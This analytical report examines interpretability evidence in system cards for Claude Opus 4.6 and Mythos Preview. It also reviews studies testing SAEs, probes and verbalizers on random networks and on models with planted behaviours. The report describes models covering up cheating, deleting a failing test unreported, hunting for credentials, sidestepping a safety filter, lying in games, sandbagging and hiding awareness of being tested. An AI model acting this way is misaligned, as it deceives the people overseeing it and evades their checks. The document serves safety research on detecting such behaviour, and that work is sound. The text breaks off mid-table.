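The table below sorts the main investigations of internals in the two cards. Each investigation counts only once per row, however many transcripts it covered, but one with mixed results can appear in more than one row. A reassuring result is evidence of a good property or of an innocent explanation. In an admitted failure, Anthropic reports that a method missed something or fell short of its purpose. The table leaves out findings that are neither good nor bad news, such as a feature for Russia that became active before Opus 4.6 answered an English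 message in Russian. The sorting is this report's judgment, not Anthropic's, and another reader might move several entries.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | Deception features after a misreported tool result; unspoken knowledge of a published experiment; suspicion of being tested during training; more cooperation with misuse when researchers suppressed test awareness; unspoken test awareness in a blackmail scenario; panic and frustration features during confused reasoning (6) | Concerning episodes flagged during training; signs that the model represented destructive actions as transgressions; two cover-ups; unspoken test awareness in audits; more cooperation with misuse when researchers suppressed test awareness; unspoken reasoning about graders; signs of desperation before cheating (7) |
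| Null searches | With test awareness suppressed, no rise in blackmail or sabotage, none in deceiving users on request or flattering them, and no hidden biology knowledge; no concerning pattern in features over training (4) | No concerning features when the model first exposed a forbidden answer; hardly any test awareness in internal use; little effect of suppression on power-seeking and self-preservation (3) |
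| Reassuring results | Innocent cause of the misreported tool result; more active features for uncertainty and accuracy on honesty tests; more active features for scepticism on flattery tests (3) | Less negative representation of its own circumstances than in earlier models; stronger representations of rigour after training (2) |
| Admitted failures | Suppression left much of the unspoken test awareness in place (1) | Weak agreement between probe and verbalizer; no SAE feature for awareness of graders; no success in tracing most changes during training to particular representations (3) |

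Detections outnumber null searches by 13 to 7, but counting the reassuring results with the null searches makes the record nearly even, with 13 pieces of bad news and 12 of good news. The entries differ greatly in length, though. The two cover-ups take up several pages with illustrated transcripts, while the null search about the forbidden answer takes up one sentence.

The extra detection in the later card is not evidence that Mythos Preview is a worse model. Anthropic calls it the best-aligned model it had trained by "essentially all available measures". The company had also just begun to monitor internals at a larger scale, and it doesn't expect most of the problems it found this way to be unique to Mythos Preview. Many of the episodes come from early versions of the model, and Anthropic has not seen the cover-up behaviour in the final version. Anthropic sometimes used what it found to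 correct problems in training, so a detection can stay on the record after the problem has been fixed.

### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Anthropic used steering on Opus 4.6, as it later did on Opus 4.8, to check whether recognising tests was inflating the model's results. Its researchers derived a direction *v* for each layer from pairs of prompts in which only one indicated a test, and subtracted 0.1*v* from the activations at every layer as the model worked. They scaled the directions so that a strength of 1 matched the average size of the activations in the middle layer. A strength of 0.1 was roughly the most they could use before the model's output began to degenerate.

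The researchers made four such directions. Two came from the same set of system prompts, which did or did not suggest an evaluation, but used activations measured in different places. A third contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation, and the fourth contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones. As a control, the researchers used directions from pairs with no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

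The clearest effect appeared in automated audits, in which one model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour from another. Suppressing the third direction made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. It cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt, and showed smaller increases in power-seeking and unprompted deception. It misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 ordinarily do, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

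Anthropic reported all four attempts, only one of which succeeded. Reporting only the success would have been a reason for suspicion. The direction that changed the model's behavior also reduced mentions of tests in its output, as one would expect if the direction really affected test awareness.

Anthropic is unsure what the result means for ordinary use. The model may help with misuse more often outside tests than its scores indicate. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it might do this with real users too. In that case, the researchers removed a defence that the model would normally have.

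In other tests, the same intervention changed almost nothing. When Opus 4.6 had opportunities to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, its rate of misconduct stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed. It also continued to resist instructions to mislead users and became no more sycophantic.

The suppression was incomplete, which weakens the null result on blackmail. The researchers sampled 50 words or word fragments from each transcript, ran the verbalizer on the activations at each, and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the unsteered model was aware of the test in a very high share of transcripts. Suppression reduced that share substantially but left it fairly high. The experiment therefore shows that blackmail stayed rare when the model was less aware of the test, but it doesn't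 show whether blackmail would stay rare if the model were completely unaware.

The measure is prone to overcounting evaluation awareness. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned an evaluation at 1% of positions, independently, it would flag 39% of transcripts in which the model was not aware of being evaluated. At 5%, it would flag 92%. If much of the awareness detected after suppression was spurious, suppression worked better than it seemed to, and the null result is stronger. The card gives no false-detection rate for this test that would show whether this was the case.

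Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 for sandbagging on two sets of practical biology questions, one about laboratory protocols and one about cloning. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested should have raised its scores if that recognition was leading it to hide knowledge, and suppressing refusal should have raised them if it was holding back on questions it considered dangerous. Neither had a significant effect. Anthropic describes the investigation as preliminary, and it does not base its decisions about dangerous capabilities on these questions.

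The company repeated the audits on an early version of Mythos Preview, steering it with three directions to suppress test awareness. All three moderately increased misbehaviour, but the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The grader gave no transcript more than 4 out of 10 for deception. A writer could truthfully report either that suppressing test awareness made Mythos Preview less safe or that it was safer than its predecessors even with test awareness suppressed.

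### An uneventful comparison

The sentence about finding no "particularly concerning patterns" in Opus 4.6 comes from a different investigation. Researchers manually inspected the SAE features whose activity had changed most between several points in the later stage of training. Besides the changes in the table, features for science-fiction AIs became less active on blackmail-style scenarios, perhaps because the model associated those scenarios less with fiction. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of test. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase and evidently did not consider it particularly concerning.

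The null result is more informative than most because Anthropic had already run the same analysis on Sonnet 4.5 and found what it calls "a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness" on tests of alignment. The method can therefore produce unfavorable results, at least about evaluation awareness.

But the comparison detects change, so a property that was strong throughout the period would not stand out. The verbalizer found high rates of unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6's blackmail tests. The two results are compatible, because the model may have had a good deal of test awareness that did not grow much over the stages compared. A reader who knew only about the null search might wrongly conclude that the model had little test awareness.

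In another investigation, a problem disappeared from a model's text but not from its activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions it had never been given from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues. The final version no longer did this when researchers repeated the prompt, so checking its text alone would have given a null result. But the verbalizer still produced phrases about Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the experiment appeared.

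### What an alarming feature can mean

In one test of Opus 4.6, a software tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so researchers asked whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

An attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the model's next word, showed two competing influences. One led from the tool's answer to 492. The stronger one led to 491 from a calculation the model had made while reading the question, before it called the tool. The model's false report of 491 seemed to come from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

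The deception features became active after the model had already written the wrong report. The verbalizer described the same moment as the start of a "deceptive response". When researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive but afterwards represented what it had done as misleading. The researchers would have had a simple and alarming account from the active features alone, and a simple and reassuring one from the graph alone.

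Amplifying a feature with an alarming label can make a model more cautious. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task, so it searched for them in the computer's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When researchers amplified this feature, the model searched for credentials less, often because it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but in this case the model never considered searching and went about the task by ordinary means.

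Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and its badness. Slight amplification can make the act more salient, while strong amplification triggers something like guilt and leads the model to refuse.

The two main methods sometimes suggest different readings. In another session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permission to a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to let the user add the permission later. SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the request as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented getting around a check without representing this as wrong.

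During training, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after its own changes made the test fail, and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading on about 10% of the words and word fragments in the transcript, although the model never wrote about it. Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of graders. It trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. This is reasonable, since the prompt had told the model about its reward. But if developers always blamed the method that found nothing, every disagreement between methods would count as a detection. Anthropic doesn't always do this, as the case of the misreported tool result shows. The company did not test whether awareness of the grader influenced what the model did.

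One of the cover-ups provides the best example of internal evidence in a model's favour. Researchers had told Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it exposed the answer by accident. Features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

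The later detections show that the SAE had features for this kind of misconduct and that they could activate in this transcript. This makes the earlier null result, their inactivity during the search, more credible. It doesn't prove that the model had no plan to obtain a forbidden answer, because the features may respond to the presence of such an answer and not to a plan to obtain one. A reader told only that "cheating" features were active would not know whether the model found the answer by accident or planned to get it.

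### How the monitored episodes reached the card

Anthropic found the "strategic manipulation" episode mentioned at the start through a monitoring procedure it ran on Mythos Preview during the later stage of training. Each step of the procedure could filter out findings, and the system card gives very few numbers.

| Step | What drops out | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| Choose features for listed concepts, and add features that stood out in earlier investigations | Properties that nobody listed or noticed | None |
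| Sample transcripts from time to time | Every transcript outside the sample | None |
| Flag transcripts whose peak activation reaches the 99th percentile of a calibration set | Misconduct that activates the features less strongly | The threshold only |
| Group the flagged transcripts with a Claude-based pipeline and remove uninteresting groups | Cases where the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction, and any the pipeline misjudges | None |
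| Filter for notable or concerning behaviour | Ordinary behaviour that activated the same features | None |
| Review the most concerning groups by hand | Less concerning groups | None |
| Choose examples for the card | "Many more" episodes | Three |

The threshold can't serve as a denominator. It is relative, so it flags the most extreme transcripts whether the model misbehaves constantly or never. It also depends on how many features Anthropic monitored. If the rule applied to 30 independent features separately, it would flag about 26% of ordinary transcripts rather than 1%. And because it uses the peak activation, a long transcript has more chances to cross it than a short one.

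Removing fiction and passages about other people's misconduct lowers the number of false detections. The next two steps keep the cases that look worst. This is the right way to find faults and fix them, but it can't show how common they are.

The three published episodes also vary in seriousness. The first is the search for grading criteria. In the second, the model could not finish a web browser task with the tools it had, so it used the computer's application finder to run commands directly. Features for "snooping" and bypassing security were active. In the third, researchers asked the model to delete some files but accidentally left out the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, and the training task was at fault. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represents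 as wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions.

Better counts are possible, because Anthropic reported some for Opus 4.6. One class of features related to suspecting a test was active for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 training transcripts. A feature for panic and anxiety was active for genuine reasons in about 0.5% of training episodes, including many in which the model expressed no distress. Readers would learn far more from similar rates for the Mythos Preview episodes than from more examples.

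Researchers studying destructive actions by Mythos Preview similarly didn't report how many features they tested. They used "a large panel" of emotions, personality traits and SAE features, and reported three groups that reliably affected such actions. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed states made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration, paranoia or carefulness did the opposite. Without the size of the panel, readers can't tell how many groups might have appeared to have an effect by chance. But Anthropic also found that in transcripts it had not steered, activity in the positive emotions was higher just before a destructive action, which makes a fluke less likely. The effect of positive emotions also surprised the researchers, which is slight evidence that they didn't find only what they expected.

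### One investigation, several rates

Anthropic disclosed more figures when it measured test awareness in Mythos Preview. It distinguished awareness that appears in the model's text from unverbalized evaluation awareness, which appears only in its activations. Researchers first removed audits in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then applied the verbalizer to the position just before each of the model's turns, and another model judged whether the verbalizer's description suggested a test. The results depend heavily on the unit of analysis.

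| Unit | Share with signs of test awareness | Signs that count |
|---|---|---|
| One turn by the model in an audit | 7.6% | In the text, the activations or both |
| One conversation branch in an audit | 28.7% | In the activations but not the text |
| One full audit transcript | A majority | In the activations |
| One turn in internal coding work | About 0.3% (7 of about 2,700) | In the activations |

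An auditing model can start several conversations with its target in one investigation. The target sees each conversation, or branch, as a separate context, and a full transcript contains all of them. Longer units produce higher rates because a single sign of awareness is enough to count. If 7.6% of turns showed awareness and turns were independent, 27% of four-turn conversations and 51% of nine-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. Real turns are not independent, since a suspicious scenario stays suspicious, but the calculation shows how the first three figures can describe the same behaviour. The figure for full transcripts may also be too high, because some investigations end with a "debrief" in which the auditor talks more openly about evaluation.

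The fourth figure differs for another reason: it comes from real work. The 2,700 turns were spread over 465 transcripts, and the seven turns came from at most seven of them, so no more than 1.5% of transcripts showed any awareness of being tested. Such awareness was far more common in audits, whether we count turns or transcripts. The verbalizer is therefore unlikely to have been reporting awareness indiscriminately. Anthropic cautions that the verbalizer might report awareness more readily in high-stakes situations, which are common in audits and rare in coding.

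A further 9.4% of audit turns were ambiguous. Anthropic left them out, which favours the model, since counting them would raise the figure from 7.6% to 17%. But the company also chose a method that looks for awareness the model doesn't mention, and most of the 7.6% came from that method.

How alarming these figures are is also debatable. The model was right that the audits were tests, and the danger is that it might behave differently because it recognized them. Unverbalized awareness was especially common in scenarios that threatened the model with shutdown, gave it a lot of autonomy or let it discover wrongdoing, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in its alignment scores on those scenarios. The steering experiments did show some effect, mostly on cooperation with misuse.

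The main weakness in the evidence is that the methods disagree. Anthropic built a probe for test awareness from prompts that did or did not describe a situation as a test, and reports that the probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. If both methods are meant to measure the same thing, at least one of them measures it poorly.

The card then illustrates unverbalized awareness with four conversations that both methods flagged. In one, a user of a fictional illegal marketplace asks the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refuses and discusses nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, while the verbalizer's output mentions a safety evaluation. The others involve hidden advertising, a user who may be suicidal and a discussion of consciousness. Anthropic reasonably says that agreement between the methods gives it more confidence in these cases.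 But all four were in the top 5% of the probe's results, and the verbalizer flagged up to 7.6% of turns, so even unrelated methods would both flag up to about 38 turns in 10,000. Four examples of agreement could easily exist by chance, and they look more convincing than the weak correlation between the methods would suggest.

### What reached summaries and readers

A journalist could use these rates to write an accurate headline saying that Mythos Preview secretly suspected a test in most investigations, that it showed signs of suspicion in 1 turn in 13, or that it almost never did so at work. The first would probably attract the most readers.

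A few reports on neighbouring models vary in which findings they include. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 4.6 improves agentic performance and model safety* (2026) reports that audits found low rates of misaligned behaviour, and that Anthropic tried new interpretability methods to catch problems that standard tests might miss. It doesn't mention what those methods found, so it leaves out the deception features as well as the uneventful comparison and the null result on biology.

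In an article on Opus 4.7, the technology site allthings.how chose to report a worrying result, that suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models. The article says Anthropic had not fully resolved the question before release. It also says that fewer than 1% of transcripts in the ordinary audit mentioned evaluation, but that figure covers only what the model wrote. In Mythos Preview, unverbalized awareness was much more common than verbalized awareness, so a low rate of mentions is poor evidence of a low rate of awareness.

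In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz picked out a reassuring result from the same card, that the model's internal representations of emotion were positive. He immediately added that he didn't think Anthropic had summarised its welfare findings well, and that he believed something had gone seriously wrong in that area.

Of these three reports, one left out every result about internals, one chose an alarming result, and one chose a comforting one. Three reports are far too few to show which way the press leans, but they do show that an outlet can change the balance of the record without making a factual error.

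Developers make a similar choice when they write their own summaries, which many people read instead of the full card. The abstract for Opus 4.6 names the interpretability methods but gives none of their results. In its summary of the later Mythos 5 card, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicate awareness that these are transgressive. The summaries therefore included an alarming finding about internals and left out an uneventful one. A preference for alarming findings could explain this, but the Mythos 5 finding also concerns misconduct that customers would want to know about, and a search that finds nothing seldom has such practical importance.

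### One company's record

All these findings about internals come from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. Developers differ in how much they publish about safety tests in general. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the contrast between Anthropic and Google "stark". He describes Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview that often mentioned a test without giving its result, whereas Anthropic published about 150 pages on Opus 4.5. He also complains that Anthropic's card withheld some results. His comparison covers only one report from each company and is not about internals, so we can't infer from it how much Google DeepMind studies Gemini's internals. It also doesn't cover OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

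Readers can't tell from Anthropic's system cards whether its models have more concerning properties than its competitors' models. Suppose two developers have identical models. The first investigates twenty properties, detects five and publishes everything. The second investigates the same properties and publishes nothing, or never investigates them at all. In either case, counting published detections would make the first developer's model look worse.

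Other companies' models may well represent tests as tests too, since Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that a safety researcher had written their role-play prompts. The 7.6% figure is less likely to generalise because it depends on Anthropic's audits, its verbalizer, the position at which researchers applied the verbalizer and the model that judged the descriptions. Another developer could get a very different figure from a model with the same tendencies.

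Null results in Anthropic's system cards for several models could all be wrong because of one shared weakness in its tools, such as an SAE with no feature for awareness of graders. Outsiders can't rerun the searches on Claude, so they have to trust Anthropic's reports of both detections and null results, even though the company sells the model.

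## How interpretability methods perform when the answer is known

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's searches on Claude, but they can try the same kinds of tools on networks where they already know what is there. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any claim about what it has learned is a false detection. Model organisms have properties planted in them, so researchers can check which ones a search misses. If false detections are common in such tests, the alarming findings on record are probably inflated. The same is probably true of the reassuring findings if misses are common.

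### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods can produce convincing findings about networks with random weights, much as the dead salmon seemed to respond to human emotions. In one example, they gave random weights to BERT, a small language model, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in the activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Someone who didn't know the weights were random could have reported that BERT represents sentiment.

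The probe probably works because "wonderful" and "dreadful" enter the network as different lists of numbers, and random layers scramble the numbers without erasing the difference. The activations contain information about sentiment, but all of it comes from the input.

Méloux and colleagues propose to test findings against randomised copies of the network. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then randomise the weights *B* times, repeat the whole analysis on each copy, and count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If there are *k* of these, the p-value is

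*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

A small value means that random networks rarely do so well.

They tried this on three kinds of probe, using 20 random copies of the model for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a large margin, but no layer passed the test against random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small open model called Pythia-160m. The final layers did much better than copies that kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) but had random layers after them. So only some kinds of published finding pass the test.

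With only 20 random copies, though, the test is crude. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the trained network fails if even one random copy matches it. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, especially as its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. The test can also be too lenient. No layer could have passed a correction for testing a dozen layers, the kind of correction the salmon study was about, and Méloux and colleagues call beating random networks a very low bar.

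Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label based on passages that activated the feature, then used the label to judge whether the feature responds to marked words in other passages. In the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as the labels for trained ones. Both scored far better than the labels for a control, which were close to chance. In the control, every word received a new random input each time it occurred.

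In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one word or a few. So the labels for the random models were probably correct about which words activated the features. A feature labelled as responding to the word "secret" may really do so, even in a network that has learned nothing. The score measures whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and a label can do this without describing anything the model learned.

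The interpretability researcher agarriga defends SAEs against this result in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, arguing that it more likely shows that automatic labelling is still poor, and that labelling should improve as language models get better at writing specific descriptions. Heap and colleagues seem to have moved in the same direction. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but in the current title they blame the metrics. They also cite earlier studies in which SAEs did distinguish trained networks from random ones, one on single-layer language models and one on models trained on chess games.

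The defence is reasonable for anyone deciding whether to keep working on SAEs. It helps readers of a system card less, because the features they see are already labelled. If the labelling is at fault, a reader who sees that a "strategic manipulation" feature was active still can't be sure what the model was representing.

### Sparse autoencoders and features planted in advance

Random networks can reveal false detections but not misses, because they contain nothing to miss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested for misses using artificial activations built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them at different strengths. They then trained four popular types of SAE, each with room for exactly 3,200 features, on these activations. A true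 feature counted as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions.

In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. One type of SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features (3 of 3,200 in one case).

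In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Representing a rare feature does little to reduce an SAE's training loss, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features in them.

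This is a problem for safety searches, because the most important representations may well be rare. A feature for hiding a failed task from a user, for example, would seldom be active in ordinary text. If real SAEs behave like the artificial ones, they are least likely to have features like this, and a search with them would find nothing whether or not the model concealed its failures. Anthropic suspected something similar when it found that its SAE had no feature for awareness of graders.

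The experiment assumes that activations are sums of separate directions that occur independently, and nobody knows how closely real models fit this description. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. But TopK's success in the simpler version shows that the result depends considerably on the type of SAE, so the 7% to 9% figure is not a general estimate of how much SAEs find.

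There is no list of true features for real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped kinds. The first kind had random dictionary directions that stayed fixed during training. The second also started with random directions, but each could move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In the third, the patterns that determined when each feature became active were random and fixed. If the standard quality measures reflect what an SAE has learned, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much better.

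The ordinary SAEs scored only slightly higher than the handicapped ones on three of the four tests. They accounted for 85% of the variation, against 79%. When a language model used the labels to predict whether a feature would be active, it was right 90% of the time for the ordinary SAEs and 87% for the handicapped ones. When a single feature had to identify a concept, the accuracies were 72% and 69%. The fourth test measured whether researchers could use features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The handicapped SAEs scored slightly higher on this test, 0.73 against 0.72.

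The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the 79% comes from the SAEs whose directions could move a little, and that was enough for them to learn a great deal. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a different, useful direction. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional model used for the main experiments typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions could not move at all, the variation accounted for fell to 58%, and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6.

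The test with a single feature is the exception, since SAEs with entirely random directions did as well on it as ordinary ones, at 70% in one comparison. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, because some of its more than 70,000 features will match almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

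### Features labelled as deception

A more direct test of an alarming label is to have a model lie and check whether the feature activates. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a hidden-role game adapted from the board game Secret Hitler. They gave each model an invented transcript of the first rounds, in which it had secretly become the leader of the Fascist side. The other players then demanded to know its allegiance, and lying gave it a better chance of winning than telling the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, and models also lied when the sides had harmless names like Snails and Slugs.

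The researchers then examined one of Google's Gemma models using ready-made SAEs with automatically labelled features. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the features expected to be active, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably so.

They also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with more than 100 features whose labels related to deception. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was secretly the leader of the Slugs, whether the researchers turned a feature all the way down or all the way up. The steering tool seemed to work, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

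A feature might be correctly labelled "deception and betrayal" and still be inactive during a lie, because the label probably came from passages about deception. "I am a Snail" is a deceptive thing for this player to say, but it isn't about deception. The same kind of feature could produce false detections, by activating when an honest model reads a spy novel, and misses, by staying inactive when a dishonest model lies in four words.

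The study is preliminary, as DeLeeuw and colleagues say. They ran 2 to 30 trials per model, too few for meaningful error bars. A lie may depend on many features at once, in which case adjusting one would not prevent it. A model that lies in a game that rewards lying may also just be playing well, which raises the difficulties with labelling real deception discussed earlier. The results are better evidence about these particular labels than about whether SAEs can represent deception.

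A second experiment gave a more encouraging result, though it is weak evidence. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. They ignored the labels and looked at SAE activations as a whole, which differed clearly depending on whether the model traded or refused. But agreeing to a trade and refusing one produce different texts, so we would expect some difference in the activations. The features that differed most concerned topics like financial transactions and quantities in structured data. The researchers also picked the features with the largest differences and then displayed those differences in the same data, which would make almost any two groups look distinct. Finally, a model that trades illegally is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

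Labelled features don't always fail, as the cheating features that became active during Mythos Preview's cover-up show.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic's figures for unverbalized evaluation awareness raise the same question of whether the tools can detect what they are meant to detect, which matters more as models talk less about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when researchers asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to show that models can mention tests less often without noticing them less often.

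Researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. The sign serves as the known answer, showing for each prompt whether the model thought it was being tested.

The sign seems to depend on what the model believes about its situation. When the instructions said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset in the comparison. When they said that it was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5% to 94%. Without either instruction, the model recognised some tests much more readily than others, producing the sign on 99.7% of multiple-choice exam questions from the benchmark MMLU but only 5% of the HarmBench requests. Its signs matched the original model's remarks about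 exam-like questions moderately well, but not its remarks about a tester's intentions. The organism therefore mostly tests whether tools can detect that a model has recognised an exam. Detecting this should be fairly easy, and recognising an exam isn't the kind of awareness that worries safety researchers most.

Donnelly and colleagues compared three families of tools: ten linear probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, and an Activation Oracle. The Jacobian Lens estimates what words an activation would lead to later in the network, and they scored how closely those words related to evaluation. They asked the Activation Oracle, a kind of activation verbalizer, whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They built all the tools from the original model, without any information about what the sign meant, and applied them to activations from before the sign appeared.

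The table shows the results for the best version of each tool on four datasets. As in Google DeepMind's SAE experiments, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

| Dataset | Best probe | Best Jacobian Lens | Best Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
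| Triggers (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

These scores overstate how well the tools perform, because Donnelly and colleagues reported the best of many versions, read at the best of 11 positions in the text. BBH is also a poor test because its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.562 for the Activation Oracle.

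A search would be weak even with a tool that scored 0.717, the highest median. If scores for prompts with and without the sign follow bell curves of the same width, a tool with that score that raised false alarms on 10% of prompts without the sign would catch only about 32% of prompts with it. In the earlier example, where 20% of models had the property, a search with these error rates that found nothing would lower the chance that a model has the property only to 16%.

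The probes built from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", did particularly badly, with medians from 0.45 to 0.56. One of these probes came from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.7. Yet the direction from one of the probes was quite effective for steering. Adding it raised the rate of signs on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.2%. So a direction can change whether a model acts as if it is being tested but be of little use for detecting when the model thinks it is. Anthropic's steering experiments may therefore be sound even if its probe for test awareness is not.

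The study has only one model organism, made from one model. Because the researchers built the tools from the original model, the later training may have moved the representations the tools rely on. The best scores came from a position before the model began to reason, when it might not yet have inferred that it was being tested. But when the researchers took readings later in the reasoning, the probes' scores fell close to chance on two of the four datasets.

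The UK institute reported a similar difficulty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where auditors could not reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from ordinary ones.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Other audits have gone better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a blind audit that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of reward hacking. This was a real success at finding the sort of property that people fear a model might hide. But four teams are too few to give a useful success rate. If each team had the same chance of success, three successes in four would be compatible with any chance from about 19% to 99%. If the teams could also use other methods, their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

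Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to measure what each tool adds. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they used two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that any was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

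| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that had the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that had the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

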